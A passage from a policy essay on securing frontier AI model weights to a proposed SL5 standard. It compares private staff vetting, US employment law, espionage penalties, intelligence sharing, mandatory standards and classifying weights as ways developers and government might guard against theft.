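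Government secrecy programs also divide information so that few people know all of it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that doing this to an extreme would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. She added that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert, which helps explain why the draft allows secure offices in cities.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research methods to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because it means restricting conversations, documents and travel. Methods are also valuable to a thief. Between 2012 and 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Limiting outbound bandwidth does not protect methods, since a ten-kilobyte code file crosses a one-megabit-per-second link in less than a tenth of a second. The draft covers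 research and software as well as weights, but much of the research and software is in the outer zone, where more people work.

The draft's transfer limit may cause the most technical difficulty for training that uses several data centers. During training, the chips repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights. A full set of corrections can be about as large as the weights, so two enclaves linked at one megabit per second would need roughly half a year to exchange a two-terabyte set once. The draft requires encrypted drives for transfers above the limit. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with one delivery a day, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rule.

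A company could avoid the problem by putting all the chips for a training run in one facility, if the facility had enough power, but it would then depend heavily on a single site. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether encrypted links could be safe enough to justify relaxing the rule.

A company might reasonably postpone most of these costs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends developing the tools now and deploying them only if models become important enough to national security, and argues that this need not slow AI progress. That argument mostly holds for research into better hardware and software, but less so for a shielded data center, because someone has to pay for it years before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Nevo would start with small facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. These would test the methods, and could also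 be used in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A company would bear only part of the harm if someone stole or sabotaged its models, and it could fall behind its competitors if it alone spent heavily on security. Nevo therefore thinks such a data center is unlikely to get built without government support.

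## 2024 to 2026, what only a government can supply

Nevo argued for government support mainly because of cost. But even a developer that could pay for everything in the draft SL5 standard would lack some of the powers that protect a classified region. The government can check its own secret files when it investigates staff, and it has officials outside the host company judge the safeguards. It can also prosecute leakers under laws written for state secrets, and its intelligence agencies may learn that a theft is being planned. A developer can imitate the staff investigations and outside review to some extent, but not the prosecutions or the intelligence gathering.

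### A private substitute for clearances

The draft replaces clearances with five sensitivity levels, based on how much access a job gives to protected models and critical systems. The levels run from 1, for ordinary employees, to 5, for the custodians of the weights. The government uses three levels for national security positions, based on the damage the holder could do to the country, according to eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*.

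Staff at all five levels fill in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The original, Standard Form 86, is the questionnaire on which applicants for security clearances list their past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. The company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, while government investigators can also consult intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whereas an employee who lies on the private version generally risks only losing their job.

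The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Until recently, the government waited much longer, five or ten years, before reinvestigating someone. Continuous vetting has now replaced those fixed intervals, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a website for cleared job seekers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, describes this vetting as monitoring of criminal, financial and terrorism databases. The draft also calls for monitoring between screenings, including periodic criminal checks at the lower levels and close observation of what level 5 staff do on protected systems. A company can monitor its own computers as closely as any agency can, but it is much less likely to learn that an employee has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

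*Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, requires investigators and the adjudicators who judge their findings to complete training to a national standard. A company would have to build or hire that expertise. But it could act faster, because most American employers can take away someone's access on suspicion alone, as long as they don't break discrimination law.

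A company can enforce two-person rules without state power. Under the draft, two authorized people must always be present in the protected rooms, and a level 5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. Everyone else, including the host's technicians, needs a level 5 escort. This arrangement would avoid the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts if the company chose custodians for technical skill as well as honesty.

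These rules make good vetting more valuable. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent, but the chance that at least two do is only 1.7 percent. Better vetting that halved each custodian's risk would cut the first figure by about half and the second by about three quarters, to roughly 0.4 percent. The calculation is too optimistic if a spy can recruit colleagues, because the risks would not be independent.

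The draft lets the company's own security chief approve the site. When a government official accredits a site, other agencies can rely on that decision, but nobody outside the company has to accept the security chief's approval. The company could have the chief report to the board and let the chief stop work that breaks the rules, but the board could still overrule or replace the chief.

Thiergart and colleagues call the sensitivity levels the strongest feasible private approximation of clearances, but doubt that they are enough. They describe private vetting as "inherently limited", and the first open question in their draft is whether it can meet SL5 without government help. Their doubt seems justified, since Snowden and Teixeira both passed government investigations, and a private check with fewer sources would presumably miss more people. Private vetters also lack the sources most likely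 to reveal links to a foreign intelligence service, the main threat SL5 addresses.

### What American employers may not do

Employment law prevents companies from copying some of the government's methods. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even asking applicants or employees to take a lie detector test. Federal agencies are exempt and may also test the staff of some defense and intelligence contractors. A developer investigating a particular theft may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to what was stolen and is reasonably suspected of involvement, but it can't routinely test everyone who handles weights. The ban probably makes little difference to developers' security, since the accuracy of polygraphs is disputed.

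The limits on private employers' background checks matter more. If an employer buys a report from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to notify the person in a separate document and get written permission. It must also give the person a copy before rejecting them because of the report, which would show a spy what the employer knew. Federal agencies can withhold the copy when disclosure would seriously jeopardize a national security investigation.

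Other laws restrict what a company may ask or collect:

- The Americans with Disabilities Act bars questions about disabilities before a job offer, so applicants could not receive a form with the SF-86's questions about mental health.
- California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, generally stops background-check companies from reporting convictions more than seven years old. It also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, which limits the "post-employment restrictions" that the draft wants for custodians.
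- Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans.

Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring under the California and Illinois laws as another open question.

Private and government hiring differ most on citizenship. Clearances are for US citizens, but the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. People on temporary visas don't have the same protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids rejecting people because of their national origin, so a developer can't refuse applicants for having Chinese or Russian backgrounds.

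Both statutes make exceptions for government requirements. An employer may reserve a job for citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and may turn away someone who does not meet the requirements of a federal security program. California similarly lifts its seven-year limit when a regulator explicitly requires an employer to look for older records. Besides giving companies better information, government involvement could therefore make lawful some restrictions that a company may not impose on its own.

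### Penalties for leaks and theft

Stealing model weights is a serious crime even though the weights aren't classified. The main federal laws are the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers information relating to the national defense, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers trade secrets.

| Conduct | Law | Maximum prison term per offense |
|---|---|---|
| Giving defense information to someone not entitled to it | Espionage Act | 10 years |
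| Losing defense information through gross negligence | Espionage Act | 10 years |
| Passing defense information to a foreign government | Espionage Act | Life, with the death penalty in some cases |
| Stealing a trade secret for commercial gain | Economic Espionage Act | 10 years |
| Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | Economic Espionage Act | 15 years |

An ordinary leak of classified information and an ordinary commercial theft of trade secrets carry the same maximum prison term. The maximums differ greatly only when the thief works for a foreign government. Prosecutors in a trade secret case must then also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit that government.

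Prosecutors in a trade secret case must also prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the secret. A developer with strong security could easily show this for its weights. Trade secret law is weaker against people who train an imitation on a model's answers, because it permits reverse engineering. It also has no equivalent of the gross negligence rule that could send a cleared official to prison for carelessly exposing defense information. An engineer who was equally careless with a model could be fired.

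Neither law has much effect on a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country. Both are aimed at insiders, and a longer sentence probably won't deter someone already willing to risk 15 years in prison. The chance of being caught likely matters more. Heavier penalties are probably the government power that a developer can most easily do without.

### Foreign staff and investors

A citizenship rule would exclude many of the people who build frontier models. Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring clearances for sensitive AI jobs could shut out foreign-born researchers and slow progress. Vetting them without a clearance is also difficult because their school, police and employment records may be abroad, sometimes in the country whose spies the developer fears. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on equivalent screening for foreign nationals or for offices outside the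 United States.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department suddenly used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that a company can make a "deemed export" when a foreign employee uses a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

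The episode suggests that a developer should know in advance which foreign employees could reach its weights and whether it could operate without those employees, but it doesn't follow that the developer should exclude them. Snowden and Teixeira were both American citizens, and a nationality rule doesn't protect against a citizen who is angry or in debt. A developer can keep the number of custodians small and let everyone else, of any nationality, work through systems that never release the weights.

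Investors rarely need access to weights, so the danger is that they could pressure the people in charge. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's recommended security measures with existing standards and found no detailed standard for vetting investors. A developer can ask who is behind a fund, refuse it a board seat or decline the money, although declining is hard for a company that needs billions for chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can use intelligence to examine some foreign stakes in American companies. If it finds an unacceptable risk, it can impose conditions or refer the deal to the president, who can block it.

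### Warnings from the intelligence agencies

Companies can buy reports on hackers from security firms and exchange information with competitors, but they can't intercept a foreign government's messages or recruit its officials. If a foreign state has made one developer's weights a priority, American intelligence agencies may be the only ones able to warn that developer.

Mitch and colleagues describe how such a warning could reach the company. Suppose an intelligence agency learns of a campaign to trick AI companies' staff into giving up their passwords. It writes a "tearline", a version of the report that leaves out the secret sources, and a lead agency sends it to the companies' security teams. The teams search their systems and report what they find. The lead agency then combines their findings, removes the companies' names and sends the results back to the intelligence agencies, which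 can give more detail to the companies that were targeted.

These exchanges often disappoint. People interviewed for the study complained that the government's information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One industry expert said that the government shared too much technical detail, which companies could find on their own, and too little about foreign states' goals.

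Security clearances would let some of a developer's staff see more, but they would have to read the classified material in a SCIF and could not repeat it to most colleagues. A security chief might have to tighten access to a model without telling its engineers why.

### Clearances through a government contract

A person can get a clearance only if they need classified information for their official duties and a government agency sponsors them, according to RAND guidance on federal vetting. The established way for a developer to meet these conditions is to sell the government something that involves classified work. This needs no new law, and several AI companies already have such contracts. Their cleared employees are subject to continuous vetting and can receive classified warnings.

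The people who guard the company's commercial weights might not get these clearances, though. Under the federal rulebook for cleared contractors, companies must request only the clearances their classified work requires and must not build up a pool of cleared staff. People guarding an ordinary commercial model don't need classified information. The company could also assign them to the government contract, but they would need real duties there.

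The contract also gives the government leverage. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (March 2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The department still told lawmakers that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about how the military could use Claude. A developer that built its security around cleared staff could lose access to vetting and classified warnings along with the contract, and might give in on other matters to avoid that.

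### Vetting and testing without a contract

Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could investigate AI companies' staff even if they do no classified work. They describe three ways to do this:

- The government could grant full clearances to people in sensitive AI jobs because their work is of national interest. Only citizens would qualify.
- It could carry out parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, and share its findings without granting a clearance. This could include foreign nationals, but would need new legal authority.
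- It could check names against security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed.

The second option seems best suited to model weights. It covers foreign staff, addresses the main gap in private vetting, and leaves the company to decide whom to trust. The third is cheaper and has precedents. One was a program, now expired, that checked staff at chemical plants against a terrorist watchlist and identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

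However, a pass or fail result alone would be hard to use. Suppose that 2 of a developer's 1,000 employees are spies, and that the check flags half of all spies and 1 percent of innocent people. It would flag one spy and about ten innocent employees, and clear the other spy. The company could not tell which of the flagged employees was the spy. The government's reasons for flagging someone are therefore much more useful than the result alone, but they are also what agencies are least willing to share.

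Any of these programs would add to DCSA's workload, and the agency already had a substantial backlog of investigations in 2025. Any of them would also give the government personal information about people who never applied to work for it.

The government could also test the companies' defenses. Its penetration testers, known as red teams, can use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of China or Russia. They can also spend longer on a test than commercial testers, who typically take two or three months. A team from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, spent eight months attacking one civilian agency's systems. Some government teams already test defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free. But these teams are short of staff, and CISA's teams lost members in 2025.

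Developers may hesitate to let a government team test their defenses. A team that reaches the weights has shown the government how to take them, which a company might regret if it were in a dispute with that government. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider would also have to agree to the testing.

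This help would give the government less leverage over a company than a contract does, since the company would lose no sales if the help ended. For the same reason, the government has less incentive to provide it. Nevo's proposed national program for SL5 includes personnel security and would give agencies a mission and a budget for this work.

### Mandatory standards

Voluntary help does not reduce the competitive pressure to spend less on security. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security programs in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are their judgments, not measurements.

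| Approach | What makes companies comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | A new law, with inspections, fines and suspensions | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Reputation, and public loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
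| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first approach would bind every developer of high-risk models. An agency in the Commerce Department would review their security plans and send inspectors, and government red teams would test their defenses. This would provide an independent judgment, which is missing when a company's own security chief approves the site. Because competitors would have to meet the same rules, complying would not put any company at a disadvantage, at least within the United States.

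Even this approach would stop short of SL5. Its standards correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4, although one would require companies to prevent sophisticated state attackers from copying weights. The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that would steadily weaken as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a model just above the threshold could be matched within a year by one well below it. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold or test models' capabilities instead.

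The proposed fines for critical failures start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the company fixes the problem. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a fixed share of revenue, such as 2 percent. A company in a close race might be willing to pay the fines, but it would find it much harder to accept a halt to training, which the agency could also order.

That power would give the government more leverage than any contract, because a company can't escape it by giving up federal sales. But a law can set out the grounds for a suspension and let companies challenge it in court. The bigger practical worry is that the agency might lack enough skilled staff. FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft showed that an understaffed reviewer can approve what it doesn't understand. Mitch and colleagues expect the government to struggle to keep up with AI, and they fear that companies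 would do only what was on the checklist.

Authorization for federal use would be quicker to introduce because it could build on FedRAMP and existing purchasing rules. It would also close a gap that now lets developers offer models to federal agencies through approved clouds without applying all the same controls to the systems where they develop those models. The proposal would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. A developer could avoid that expense by declining the work, so the government would have to choose between lowering the standard and losing access to some of the best models.

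An industry body could draw on the companies' own engineers, update its rules faster, and send assessors who don't work for the company under review, so its certification would improve on self-approval. But it wouldn't replace the state, because its members would be competitors under the same commercial pressure and could leave if the rules became expensive. Mitch and colleagues point out that even industry-run programs in other fields have relied on powers authorized by government.

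### Classifying the weights themselves

The government could in principle give weights the same legal protection as its own secrets. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that is the government's own or under its "control", meaning that an agency has authority to regulate access to it. An agency could therefore classify a model built for it under contract, but could not simply declare a company's independently developed commercial model secret. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition, and forbids classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

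Congress could go further by regulating the most dangerous models the way the Atomic Energy Act regulates information about nuclear weapons design. The Act makes that information Restricted Data no matter who produces it, so the rules can cover a private scientist's work even if no official has classified it. A similar law for models would apply nearly all the protections of a classified region, including clearances, approved buildings, government inspection and heavier penalties for espionage. It would also remove the legal obstacles to hiring only citizens. The case for such a law would be strongest for a model that could greatly help its holder build weapons or automate AI research, especially before the developer had released it.

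The developer could no longer run the model in ordinary data centers or sell access to the public, and most of its foreign staff would have to stop working on it. Officials would decide which of the developer's employees could see its most valuable product. Outside researchers would find it much harder to examine the model for dangerous behavior. The developer could also argue in court that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation, a question no court has settled for model weights.

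Classification would also give the government almost complete leverage over a developer. In a dispute over how the military uses its model, the developer could not take its business elsewhere, because it would need official permission to show the model to anyone. Mandatory standards could provide much of the same protection while leaving the developer free to sell its model.

### Keeping commercial weights in a classified region

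Neither an IL6 service nor Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors is open to a company's own commercial work, so a developer cannot avoid these choices by storing its commercial weights in one of these existing classified regions. Being unclassified would not itself rule the weights out, since agencies keep plenty of unclassified material on classified systems. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification, recorded that Congress has also created a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems without building their own facilities. That program is also for Secret and Top Secret work.

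A developer can lawfully have weights in a classified region for work the government has agreed to, as Anthropic and others do. If the government uses an unmodified commercial model, the copy there may be identical to the one that serves the public. But the developer has no right to use the region just to keep its weights safe. It would need a contract in which an agency accepted the weights for its own purposes, such as testing an unreleased model. No such arrangement for safekeeping is publicly known.

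Even with the government's consent, the developer could have trouble getting the weights out again. Before a file moves from a classified system to an ordinary one, someone has to confirm that it contains nothing classified. Nobody can do that by reading through a trillion numbers, and weights trained inside the region might have absorbed secrets from the data. Officials could verify that a file hadn't changed by comparing it with a fingerprint taken when it arrived, but they would have good reason not to release a retrained model. A developer that trained its latest model there could therefore need the government's permission to use it.
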